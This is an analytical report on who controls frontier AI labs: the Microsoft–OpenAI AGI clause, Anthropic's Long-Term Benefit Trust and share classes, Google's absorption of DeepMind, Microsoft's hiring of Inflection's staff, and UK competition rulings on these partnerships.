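A successful declaration would still have ended Microsoft's access to new research methods, its exclusive rights, and its share of OpenAI's revenue. The revenue share gave OpenAI a strong reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny that OpenAI had reached it. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) puts the share at 20%, which comes to $4 billion on yearly revenue of $20 billion. With so much money at stake for both companies, an outside panel was a sensible way to decide the question, even though it took the decision away from the nonprofit's board.

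In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved had not changed. Two months later they ended the AGI clause. OpenAI announced that its remaining payments to Microsoft would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took this wording to mean that the clause had ended.

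| | Until October 2025 | October 2025 to April 2026 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, if an expert panel agrees | The licence and payments no longer depend on it |
| Microsoft's rights to models made after AGI | None | Until 2032 | Until 2032, but not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Apparently end at AGI | End when the panel confirms AGI | Continue until 2030, up to a cap |

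The April change also helped OpenAI, because a non-exclusive licence leaves it free to sell to other partners. The nonprofit got nothing comparable. Its directors can stop OpenAI from selling a new system they consider too powerful for any company to sell, but they can no longer withdraw Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI.

### Did control pass to Microsoft, investors or management?

Microsoft gained most directly from the loss of the AGI clause, because it obtained rights to models made after AGI. It could veto OpenAI's reorganisation, and OpenAI, which needed capital, had to reorganise by a deadline set by SoftBank. That deadline let Microsoft press harder than it otherwise could have. If Microsoft had not held a veto, OpenAI might have satisfied SoftBank without giving Microsoft anything more.

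New investors did more to put the nonprofit's control of the business at risk. They wanted shares without a cap on returns, and OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control to attract capital on ordinary terms. The investors got uncapped shares and directors who must weigh shareholders' interests in most decisions, except those on safety and security. But they did not get the right to choose the directors. SoftBank's funding condition was a completed reorganisation, which OpenAI achieved with the nonprofit still in control.

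The evidence that management took control is less clear. Altman sits on both boards and dealt personally with Microsoft's leaders throughout the partnership. The outside directors probably relied on him and his staff to tell them what investors would accept, which would have given executives real authority over a decision that formally belonged to the board. But the directors hired independent financial advisers and approved the final terms unanimously, and no published testimony shows that Altman misled them about their options.

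Jennings and Bonta preserved the nonprofit's formal authority over OpenAI, which the board had been ready to give up. Without it, the Foundation would probably be a wealthy charity with a large shareholding and no say in how OpenAI is run. The two officials did less about the partnership, leaving OpenAI and Microsoft to settle how much OpenAI would depend on its partner. Neither the Delaware commitments nor the California terms limit Microsoft's licence or the size of OpenAI's cloud contracts.

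### New partners and a stock market listing

OpenAI's newer deals continue to tie investment to purchases of computing power. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity running on Amazon's Trainium chips. Having Amazon as a second large partner reduces OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, but it also adds a shareholder that earns money as a supplier whenever OpenAI trains and sells larger models. In 2019, Hood expected the profit cap to miss this kind of income.

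OpenAI could also raise money by selling shares to the public. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially filed draft paperwork for a listing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). OpenAI was valued at $852 billion at the time. It had not decided when to list and said that it "may be a while", because some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. Nate Elliott, an analyst at Emarketer, thought that OpenAI had few other sources of the enormous amount of capital it needs.

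If OpenAI Group went public, shareholders could not elect its directors unless the Foundation gave up that right, and California would get 21 days' notice before it did. But a falling share price would give directors another reason to avoid delays. OpenAI would also have to publish a prospectus, so outsiders could check its description of the Foundation's powers against the certificate of incorporation. They might also learn whether anything in the Microsoft contract stops Microsoft from using a model that the safety committee has held back.

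## Does Anthropic's trust keep its power when partners own part of the company?

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, but neither can vote on who sits on its board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, chooses most of the directors. Microsoft had a right to approve changes to OpenAI's structure and used it to win better terms, but Anthropic's partners have no known right of that kind over the trust. The trust could still lose its power, because some shareholders can vote to change it and because it acts only through directors who have to deal with the partners.

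### The 2023 design

Anthropic's founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful, that laws did not yet restrain the companies building it, and that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led commercially. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe the trust as a way to pursue both aims. They were Anthropic's outside lawyers and helped draft the arrangement, so their account is more reliable on its terms than on its merits.

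Anthropic created a special kind of share, Class T, at the close of a funding round in 2023, and only the trust can hold it, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Five trustees run the trust. Anthropic chose the first five, and the trustees have picked their own successors since then. They serve renewable one-year terms. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before appointing a new trustee, but don't need their agreement.

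The Class T shares let the trustees elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and finally three. The third seat was due in May 2027, or eight months after Anthropic's board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. It came in November 2024, which puts the board's determination in March 2024. Amazon invested another $2.75 billion that month, so a partner's money probably brought forward the trust's right to elect a majority.

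The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. This right to information partly addresses the information problem Aghion and Tirole described, but the trustees have to know what to ask for. Amazon and Google also resell Claude, so Anthropic might be able to treat some details of its dealings with them as confidential.

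Morley and colleagues list three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this override a "failsafe" for shareholders and said the majority it required would grow over time.

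### Could Amazon and Google have used the override?

Early critics worried that the override made the trust worthless. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that outsiders could not assess the trust without knowing how large a majority the override required. The post added that Amazon and Google might control a large fraction of the shares, and that investors who cared mainly about profit might then easily reach that majority.

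The numbers became public in 2024, when *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported on the company's charter, obtained from the state of Delaware. Shareholders could meet the threshold either in one combined vote or by winning separate votes in three groups.

| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined vote | 75% of all votes | 85% of all votes |
| Separate votes: founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
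| Separate votes: Series A preferred stock, from an early funding round | Majority | 50% |
| Separate votes: all other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |

Non-voting preferred shares did not count in any of these votes, and the combined vote also left out the trust's own shares. By late 2025 it was publicly known that Amazon and Google held no voting shares. The critics' fear that these two partners could form the majority themselves was therefore mistaken, though they were right that the thresholds mattered.

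Excluding the partners' shares from the vote makes the other shareholders' votes count for more. If 28% of a company's shares cannot vote, 85% of the votes represent only about 61% of the company. An override would therefore have needed support from a smaller share of the company than the 85% figure suggests, though all of that support would have had to come from shareholders other than Amazon and Google.

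The charter also required 75% of the directors to approve any change to its provisions on the trust. On a five-member board that means four directors, so once the trust had elected three, changing those provisions would have required votes from at least two of them. The post's writer, who admitted not having the legal background to find a hidden loophole, worried more about the separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

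loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reached a different conclusion from the version of the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026. loops found no provision that would let other shareholders override the trust. Turning the Class T share into an ordinary share required the trust's own consent as well as large majorities in several other classes. loops presumed that the trust agreement contained the real override. If so, the thresholds in the charter were never the whole story, and only someone who had read the agreement could have said how secure the trust was.

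### How the trust has used its powers

The trust planned to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, Jay Kreps, until May 2024. Two of the original five trustees left in the meantime, and the trust had not replaced either by mid-2024. One was Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

In November 2024, the trust gained the right to elect three of Anthropic's five directors. Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven, and since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four. It filled its fourth seat in April 2026 with Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He joined Kreps, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the business executive Chris Liddell. The trust had gained the right to elect a majority about 17 months before its directors formed one.

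That majority lasted about a month, until Kreps resigned in May. The trust had still not replaced him when loops described the board in October. The board then consisted of the trust's three directors and three elected by the preferred shareholders, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. The charter gave the chief executive an extra vote to break a tie, unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had wanted to hold back a model that summer and the other three had disagreed, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could have decided the matter.

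The trust went about five months without the board majority it exists to provide in a crisis. The trustees could have ended this by appointing a director, so their formal authority was intact. The directors they choose also don't have to vote together. Nothing suggests that Amazon or Google had anything to do with the delay. Finding a director with the right experience and no ties to a rival or a customer may simply take time.

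Investors also had more power over board decisions until some point before September 2026. Earlier versions of the charter required certain decisions, listed in a private investors' agreement, to be approved by either the preferred shareholders' director or 61% of the board. On a seven-member board, 61% means five directors, so the trust's four could not have made those decisions alone. loops found that Anthropic had dropped this clause from the charter, though the private agreement may still give investors some rights. The clause benefited holders of voting preferred stock, which did not include Amazon or Google.

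Anthropic has not announced any case in which the trust, or the directors it elected, overruled the company's managers. The two sides may have agreed on every important question, or the directors may have avoided disagreements they expected to lose. The public record is not enough to tell which.

### Who votes after the stock market listing

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a new structure that would give the seven co-founders collective control of most shareholder votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The structure took effect when the company listed in November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock, and Lichtenberg (2026) explains who holds them in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon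 Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
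| N | Mainly Amazon, Google and other partners | None, except where the law requires one | Yes, the same as Class A |

Three of the seven directors are elected by general vote, and the founders have enough votes to decide those elections on their own. The trust elects the other four. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that one of those four seats requires additional approval. If that approval must come from outside the trust, the trust can fill only three seats on its own, one short of a majority.

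The founders keep their 50.1% of the votes however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would not reduce their votes. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The Class F share disappears once the number of founders at the company has stayed below three for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust could outlast the founders' control.

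Zinner cites the final prospectus, which puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% of the company and Google's at 13.4%. The underwriters later bought extra shares, which reduce both percentages slightly. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic also placed 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, in its own Public Benefit Fund. If that 5% is accurate, the company has about 17 billion shares, and Amazon's stake would have been worth about $200 billion at the $83 offer price. Amazon therefore has a strong financial interest in Anthropic's decisions, even though it has no vote on them.

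Class N holders still have a small say, because Delaware law generally gives a class of shareholders a vote on charter changes that would damage its rights. Amazon and Google could therefore resist a change that made their shares worth less than Class A shares, but this right gives them no vote on the trust.

Partners cannot convert their shares into votes for themselves. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when a partner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, and the buyer gets the vote. Even if Amazon and Google sold all their shares to a single investor, that investor would have only part of the 49.9% that all Class A shareholders divide. The sale would matter more after the founders' share disappeared, because Class A shareholders would then elect three directors, though the trust would still elect four.

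### Who can override the trust now?

Mowshowitz, who read the October prospectus in full, writes that founders and employees can together overrule the trust. His one-line summary does not include the majority each group needs. Other reports about the new employee shares are consistent with his summary. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) found that Class E shares vote only on "specified protections". In September, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) reported a plan to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

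The thresholds in the old charter cannot have survived unchanged, because they depended on preferred stockholders and the new structure has only common stock. Before the listing, venture investors with voting preferred shares could help to override the trust or to block an override. The earliest investors, including the AI safety donor Jaan Tallinn, were part of the Series A group and could refuse their consent in the separate votes. Employees now seem to have taken over that role.

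If the founders vote through the Class F share, at least four of the seven would normally have to agree. The percentage of employees who must join them matters most. If a bare majority is enough, the founders would need to persuade only the half of the staff most sympathetic to them. If 85% is required, a fairly small group of worried employees could protect the trust. Amazon, Google and the other Class N holders have no vote in either case. Public shareholders might have an indirect say if the founders split and the Class F share followed the Class A vote.

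OpenAI's staff defeated its board in 2023 by threatening to leave for Microsoft. Anthropic's employees could get their way without a partner's offer, because they have a vote, but only if the founders vote with them. Founders and employees both hold shares whose value depends on the company's growth, so a long delay to a major model might turn them against the trust for the same financial reason that OpenAI's staff turned against their board.

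### What the partners hold instead of votes

Partners' contracts give them rights that, according to Zinner, their shares do not. These rights cover when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, which deliveries release payments, and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner adds that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic, and no published evidence shows it either.

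Google's largest source of contractual leverage over Anthropic is money it has promised but not yet paid. Nolan (2026) reported that Google committed up to $40 billion in April 2026, of which $30 billion depended on milestones. Just before the listing, Anthropic could still ask for $20 billion, subject to conditions that include its revenue. Google then bought about $10 billion of shares in the private sale that accompanied the listing. This purchase counted towards its promise, so only $10 billion now depends on the conditions.

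AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. It paid $2.5 billion at the listing, which counts toward the first milestone payments. The two purchases turned $12.5 billion of conditional money into cash. That was nearly half of the $26 billion private sale, so the sale brought in much less new money than it seemed to. The purchases also reduced the partners' hold over Anthropic, because the partners can no longer withhold that money.

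Broadcom has the most varied interests in Anthropic. It supplies equipment that Anthropic rents, offers to lend Anthropic money for the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its shares at the listing. If Anthropic fell behind on its payments, Broadcom could put pressure on it as a lessor or a lender. Amazon's further investment depends on computing milestones.

Such rights matter most to a company short of cash, and Anthropic has plenty. It expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale, on top of its existing cash, while Zinner puts its contractual commitments for the twelve months after September at $70.7 billion. Google's remaining $10 billion is small by comparison. The total cost of Anthropic's compute commitments is a better reason for directors to worry about revenue, but that pressure would exist whichever companies supplied the chips.

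Some reports also mention a 12% cap on Amazon's stake, which seems to conflict with the 14.6% in the prospectus. The underwriters' extra shares don't explain the gap, since they would reduce Amazon's stake by only about 0.1 percentage points. Any such cap must therefore have ended by the time of the listing or have limited something narrower than Amazon's total ownership, so it does not now hold that total to 12%. Nolan reported in June that Amazon's investment was split between preferred stock and notes that could convert into shares, and notes became shares when Anthropic listed. A cap that excluded unconverted notes would be consistent with both figures, but this is a guess.

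Partners with non-voting shares might still be able to sue to enforce the terms of the trust. Under the 2023 design, groups of shareholders could do so if they had held enough of the company's equity for long enough, and Morley and colleagues described this test in terms of equity, not votes. The trustees must pursue a purpose that combines profit with the company's mission, so a partner could in theory argue that they had neglected profit. A reader who had asked about the clause commented under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that it is a normal feature of Delaware law and applies only if the trust breaks its rules. A court would probably give the trustees wide discretion in balancing the two aims, so such a lawsuit seems a weak threat. There is no sign that any partner has threatened to sue.

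The trust has some protection against a partner that tried to buy control. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter required the company to give the trustees at least five days' notice before transferring shares that carried half or more of the votes. It also had to notify them before transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could not veto a transfer just because they were notified, but they would have time to act through their directors. The second rule matters more for a partner that doesn't need votes, because a company that held the model could continue the work without Anthropic's board, as Microsoft could have continued OpenAI's work without OpenAI's board.

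### Partners, founders or nobody yet?

Partners do not threaten the trust's formal authority. They can't vote for directors, join the override or gain votes by holding on to their shares. The listing also made them less important as sources of money. They still matter as suppliers of compute and sellers of Claude, and any pressure would reach the trust through its directors. A director might vote against a delay because they thought it would make Anthropic lose its next block of chips, and the trustees might never learn the reason.

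The trustees are not well placed to notice this. According to the prospectus, Popular AI reports, they have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, so they influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. The current chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and the fifth seat was vacant at the time of the listing. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks good for governance but not for AI safety. That may be unfair to Stubbs, who advises the US government on security, but the trustees still depend heavily on Anthropic's executives to explain what a model can do and how a partner would react to a delay.

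Founders and employees threaten the trust's power more directly than partners do, because they can apparently change its powers and partners cannot. The founders also elect three directors, and Dario Amodei had the deciding vote while the trust left a seat empty. But the founders created the trust and let it choose most of the board, and they could have kept those seats if they had meant to ignore it. Giving up the seats was less of a sacrifice, though, if they can still overrule the trust.

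No one has yet tested the trust's power. The trust has elected directors, sometimes slowly, but nobody has publicly tried to override it, and no director it elected is known to have opposed a release the founders wanted.

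## What happened to safety arrangements when a partner absorbed the lab?

A partner that cannot outvote a lab's safety body can still bypass it by buying the lab or hiring its staff. Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014, and Microsoft hired most of the staff of the chatbot company Inflection AI in 2024. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded both labs, and both had made formal commitments about safety or the public good.

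### What Google promised DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. According to Hodson's 2019 magazine investigation *DeepMind and Google*, they did not need to sell it, because DeepMind had cash and a plan to pay for its research by making games. But Google could offer far more money and computing power. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms, and Google bought the company for about $600 million in January 2014.

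Hassabis has said that the sale agreement ruled out military use of DeepMind's work: "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes" (quoted in Turner, 2026, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*).

Hodson revealed another contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies signed in the year before the sale. It put any AGI that DeepMind built under the control of an Ethics Board, so that Google could not take over the technology on its own. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson the board gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Another source said all three founders sat on it, but the companies kept its membership secret.

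Because the agreement is secret, outsiders cannot tell who could go to court if Google broke it. Google became DeepMind's only shareholder, so if DeepMind itself held the right to sue, Google could appoint directors who would never use it. The right would have been safer with the founders, although they now worked for Google, and safest with someone outside both companies. The agreement also seems to have covered only AGI. Like the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, it would have given the board no say over powerful systems built before AGI.

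DeepMind's health division was an early test of a weaker kind of promise. In 2016 Suleyman set up the division to build an app that would warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. He wrote that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", and he recruited a panel of prominent outsiders to review the work. In November 2018 Google announced it would absorb the division, and the hospitals got three days' notice.

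One panel member, Mike Bracken, had already resigned. People familiar with the matter told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was mostly window-dressing, and that Suleyman had scoffed at giving it the powers of a company's non-executive directors. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, replied that its members were more useful because they could speak publicly. The panel still had no means of stopping Google. The hospitals were in a stronger position because they had contracts, and DeepMind said it would move those contracts to Google only with their consent.

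### The talks on independence

DeepMind's founders kept trying to secure more than the 2014 terms gave them. They negotiated for years with Google and its parent company, Alphabet, over options that included a partial spin-off and a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build.

According to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. It is unclear whether this board replaced the one in the 2014 agreement.

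DeepMind's founders had a much stronger bargaining position in 2013, when Google needed their signatures. After the sale, they needed Google's consent to spin the lab off, and it could not easily have funded itself. It lost £282 million in 2017 and spent £200 million on staff alone.

The founders' remaining leverage was that they and their researchers could leave. Hodson reported that many employees felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, which would rather keep them than see them join Facebook or Apple. This probably helps explain why Google interfered little with DeepMind's research in the first five years. But this leverage depended on a willingness to leave, and Hassabis stayed.

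Turner reports that Hassabis later told his biographer he had at first wanted safety arrangements to be "trustless", meaning they would not depend on anyone's good faith. He decided instead to build trust with Google's leaders and take part in discussions when safety questions came up. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined Google DeepMind. The merger gave him more influence over Google's AI but ended most of DeepMind's remaining separation from the company.

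### Who decides at Google DeepMind now

The main safety policy is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1. It sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. When a model reaches one, its developers prepare safeguards and write a safety case, an argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release.

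Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum within Google DeepMind that approves model releases. An AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members sits above it. Alphabet's outside directors are the closest thing to an independent check, but they represent Alphabet's shareholders. Google DeepMind has no equivalent of OpenAI's nonprofit safety committee or Anthropic's trust. One review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the latest update overall but called its governance section "thin" and said the framework still relied on the company's own judgment.

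The promise about military use has fared worse. In 2018 DeepMind publicly pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons. That same year, Google published principles that ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the announcement of new principles that dropped both prohibitions.

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner their assessment. In April Google signed a classified deal that reportedly restricts the military even less than OpenAI's does. Turner resigned in June.

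Turner campaigned against the deal and lost, so his judgment that Hassabis achieved nothing by taking part in Google's decisions is partisan. He concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse. But the change to the principles is public, and Hassabis, who had negotiated the original ban, announced the change himself. Whatever the 2014 contract said, the people with the best claim to enforce it were by then Google executives with no apparent wish to do so.

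### What Microsoft took from Inflection

Inflection was a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI Group and Anthropic. Suleyman ran it after leaving Google. In 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft, at a valuation of $4 billion. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded Inflection with Suleyman, also sat on Microsoft's board.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 employees. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) reported that Microsoft also agreed to pay the company $650 million. According to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, $620 million of this was for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models. Verdict reported that the other $30 million covered legal rights connected with the mass hiring. Microsoft did not formally buy any of Inflection's assets.

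Inflection remained an independent company, but GZERO Media called what was left a "husk". The company had few AI researchers left and was looking for ways to pass on some of its computing capacity. It shifted its focus from its consumer chatbot, Pi, to selling to large businesses.

The licence fee went largely to Inflection's investors. Maginative reported that the company planned to use it to give them a modest return. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion, more than twice the fee, so repaying them in full must have required other money, perhaps cash it had not yet spent.

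After the Microsoft deal, Inflection's directors still had a public benefit duty, but the staff who left for Microsoft joined an ordinary corporation without one. The duty should also have applied when the directors decided whether to accept the deal. But if the founders and most of the staff were leaving anyway, refusing would have left Inflection without those people or the money from the deal, so even a director who cared only about the public purpose might have signed.

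Hardly anyone could have challenged that decision. If Inflection registered in Delaware, as most US start-ups do, only its shareholders could have sued to enforce the duty, and they would generally have needed at least 2% of the shares. In that case, the people able to sue were the investors whom the deal was repaying, including Microsoft. No one could have acted for the public, because the state attorneys general who intervened at OpenAI relied on their authority over charities, and Inflection was not a charity.

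Microsoft wanted people to build its own AI products. None of this suggests that it did the deal to escape the duty, though the result would have been the same if it had.

### Buying the lab or hiring its people

A legal takeover at least forces the buyer to negotiate with whoever controls the lab. DeepMind's founders could demand an ethics board and a military ban because Google could not buy the company without their agreement. Those safeguards later weakened because Google then owned the company it had made the commitments to.

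When a partner hires the lab's staff instead of buying the lab, there may be no such negotiation. Each employee resigns and signs a new contract, and the lab's board has to approve only the licence. The charter stays the same, but it governs a company that no longer does the work. In a lab with a benefit trust or a controlling nonprofit, the trustees could keep all their voting rights but have no important decisions left to make. Hiring the staff therefore leaves a safety body with less influence than a takeover that preserves some of the lab's terms.

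The large labs are exposed to both routes to different degrees. The OpenAI Foundation can block a merger, but apparently not most technology licences. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, where courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Competition law may be an obstacle, since the UK's Competition and Markets Authority later treated the Inflection hiring as a merger.

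A lab's size is probably a better protection. Microsoft's payment came to about $9 million for each of Inflection's 70 employees. Its 2023 offer to OpenAI's staff, which it never had to honour, would have cost about $25 billion. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.4 trillion at its listing price, and its employees would have to give up unvested shares to leave. A partner could still hire a few dozen of the most important researchers, but hiring everyone would be expensive.

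DeepMind and Inflection are too few cases to show how often dependence on a partner ends in absorption, and both are extreme. DeepMind's founders chose to sell before the lab had a large business of its own, and Inflection was a young company with a small staff. Neither case includes a recorded attempt by a safety body to stop the release of a dangerous model. The two cases are better evidence of how a safeguard can lose its force once a partner employs the lab's staff than of what Amazon or Google could do to Anthropic through a supply contract.

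### Safety work inside a large company

Absorption may still be compatible with good safety work. Google could fund DeepMind's research for years without requiring a profit, which spared the lab the pressure to sell products that OpenAI and Anthropic have faced. In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third frontier company to publish a safety policy, which it has since revised three times. In April 2025 it published a 145-page paper on the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, which Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) described as a call for renewed long-term planning.

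Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune (2025) that the paper was an "admirable effort" but that much more was needed. He was concerned that companies were closer to building superhuman AI than to understanding how to control it, a concern that applies equally to independent labs.

A large company can fund excellent safety research and still refuse to let anyone else overrule it. Google DeepMind published the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 4 February 2025, the same day that Google dropped its prohibitions on AI for weapons and surveillance. The framework covers dangerous capabilities, while the prohibitions restricted which customers Google could serve. A company can accept stricter testing more easily when it keeps the final decision, whereas banning a type of customer costs it revenue it can already identify.

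The Pentagon dispute also gives some reason to doubt that ownership was decisive. OpenAI was not part of a larger company, and it made a deal too. Anthropic relied on Google and Amazon for computing, but it refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance even though the government labelled it a supply chain risk. Independence let Anthropic's leaders refuse, but OpenAI's leaders had much the same choice. Google's internal reviews also have some influence, since the company stopped bidding for a military drone contract, apparently after an ethics review.

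Staff are now trying to recover part of what DeepMind's founders failed to get. Google adopted its weapons prohibition in 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, employees seeking union recognition asked Google to restore the prohibition, create an independent ethics oversight body and give them the right to refuse work on moral grounds. In October the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over Google DeepMind's military contracts, according to Biddle (2026).

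Two unions applied in November to the UK body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. By 1 December, a vote among about 1,200 London staff was expected soon, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026).

If the unions win, Google will have to negotiate with a body it does not appoint. But UK law obliges an employer in that position to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so Google could still refuse to discuss an ethics board.

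## Have competition authorities found that partners control labs?

No competition authority has found that a partner controls OpenAI or Anthropic. The closest any came was in March 2025, when the CMA, the UK's competition authority, concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. Competition officials can demand contracts and internal messages that nobody else outside the companies sees, so their findings are some of the best independent evidence on how these partnerships work. But they were investigating competition, and safety came up only in passing.

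### What the law counts as control

UK merger law recognises three levels of power over a company. An investor has material influence if it can affect the company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals. It has de facto control if it can determine that policy without holding a majority of the votes. The highest level is a controlling interest, which normally means outright voting control. The CMA explained in its OpenAI decision that policy here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial aims.

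The CMA can review a deal only if it gives the investor a higher level of control and the deal is large enough. When the CMA looked at Anthropic in 2024, a deal was large enough if the lab had UK sales above £70 million or if the lab and the investor together supplied at least 25% of some product in the UK. For a completed deal, the CMA usually has four months to act after the facts become public.

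An investor can have material influence over a company without threatening or vetoing anything. Guidance quoted in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) allows officials to consider whether a company would avoid certain strategies because it expected them to cause conflict with the investor. This is close to the case in which a lab's directors never propose a delay because they can guess how a partner would react. A contract for compute or distribution can also give a partner influence if the lab comes to depend on it. Warning signs include exclusivity and terms that restrict how the lab sells its technology.

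European Union law sets a higher threshold. A merger takes place when one company becomes able to exercise "decisive influence" over another on a lasting basis. Holding most of the votes would normally be enough, and a right to veto the budget or the choice of senior managers might be, but winning a single dispute would not.

In the United States, the FTC studied the partnerships under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to answer questions and hand over documents without accusing them of wrongdoing. A 6(b) study can describe a partnership in detail, but it doesn't determine whether one company controls another.

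### Five decisions in Britain

The CMA ruled on five AI deals in less than a year.

| Partner and lab | Date | Did the partner have influence? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | 17 May 2024 | No | No power to review |
| Microsoft and Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Yes, it took over part of the business | Reviewed as a merger and cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Left undecided | No power to review, because the deal was too small |
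| Alphabet (Google) and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No | No power to review |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Yes, but not control | No power to review, because its influence had not risen to control |

Mistral, a French lab, was the simplest case. Microsoft had invested €15 million, which would have become a stake of less than 1%, and Mistral got most of its compute elsewhere. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* argued that the CMA's test could catch only a few of the ways a lab becomes dependent on a supplier.

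The OpenAI case took much longer, about 14 months in total according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025). The CMA invited comments three weeks after Sam Altman's dismissal and return, because it suspected that Microsoft's part in those events had given Microsoft control of OpenAI. It formally opened the inquiry on 4 March 2025 and announced its decision the next day, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023).

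Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. The admission carried little risk, because the CMA's deadline for reviewing influence that began in 2019 had passed years earlier. The CMA had not pursued the original investment because OpenAI was not selling anything in Britain at the time. Only a step up to control would count as a new merger, and even very strong influence would not have been enough, so the CMA had to decide whether Microsoft's influence had grown into control.

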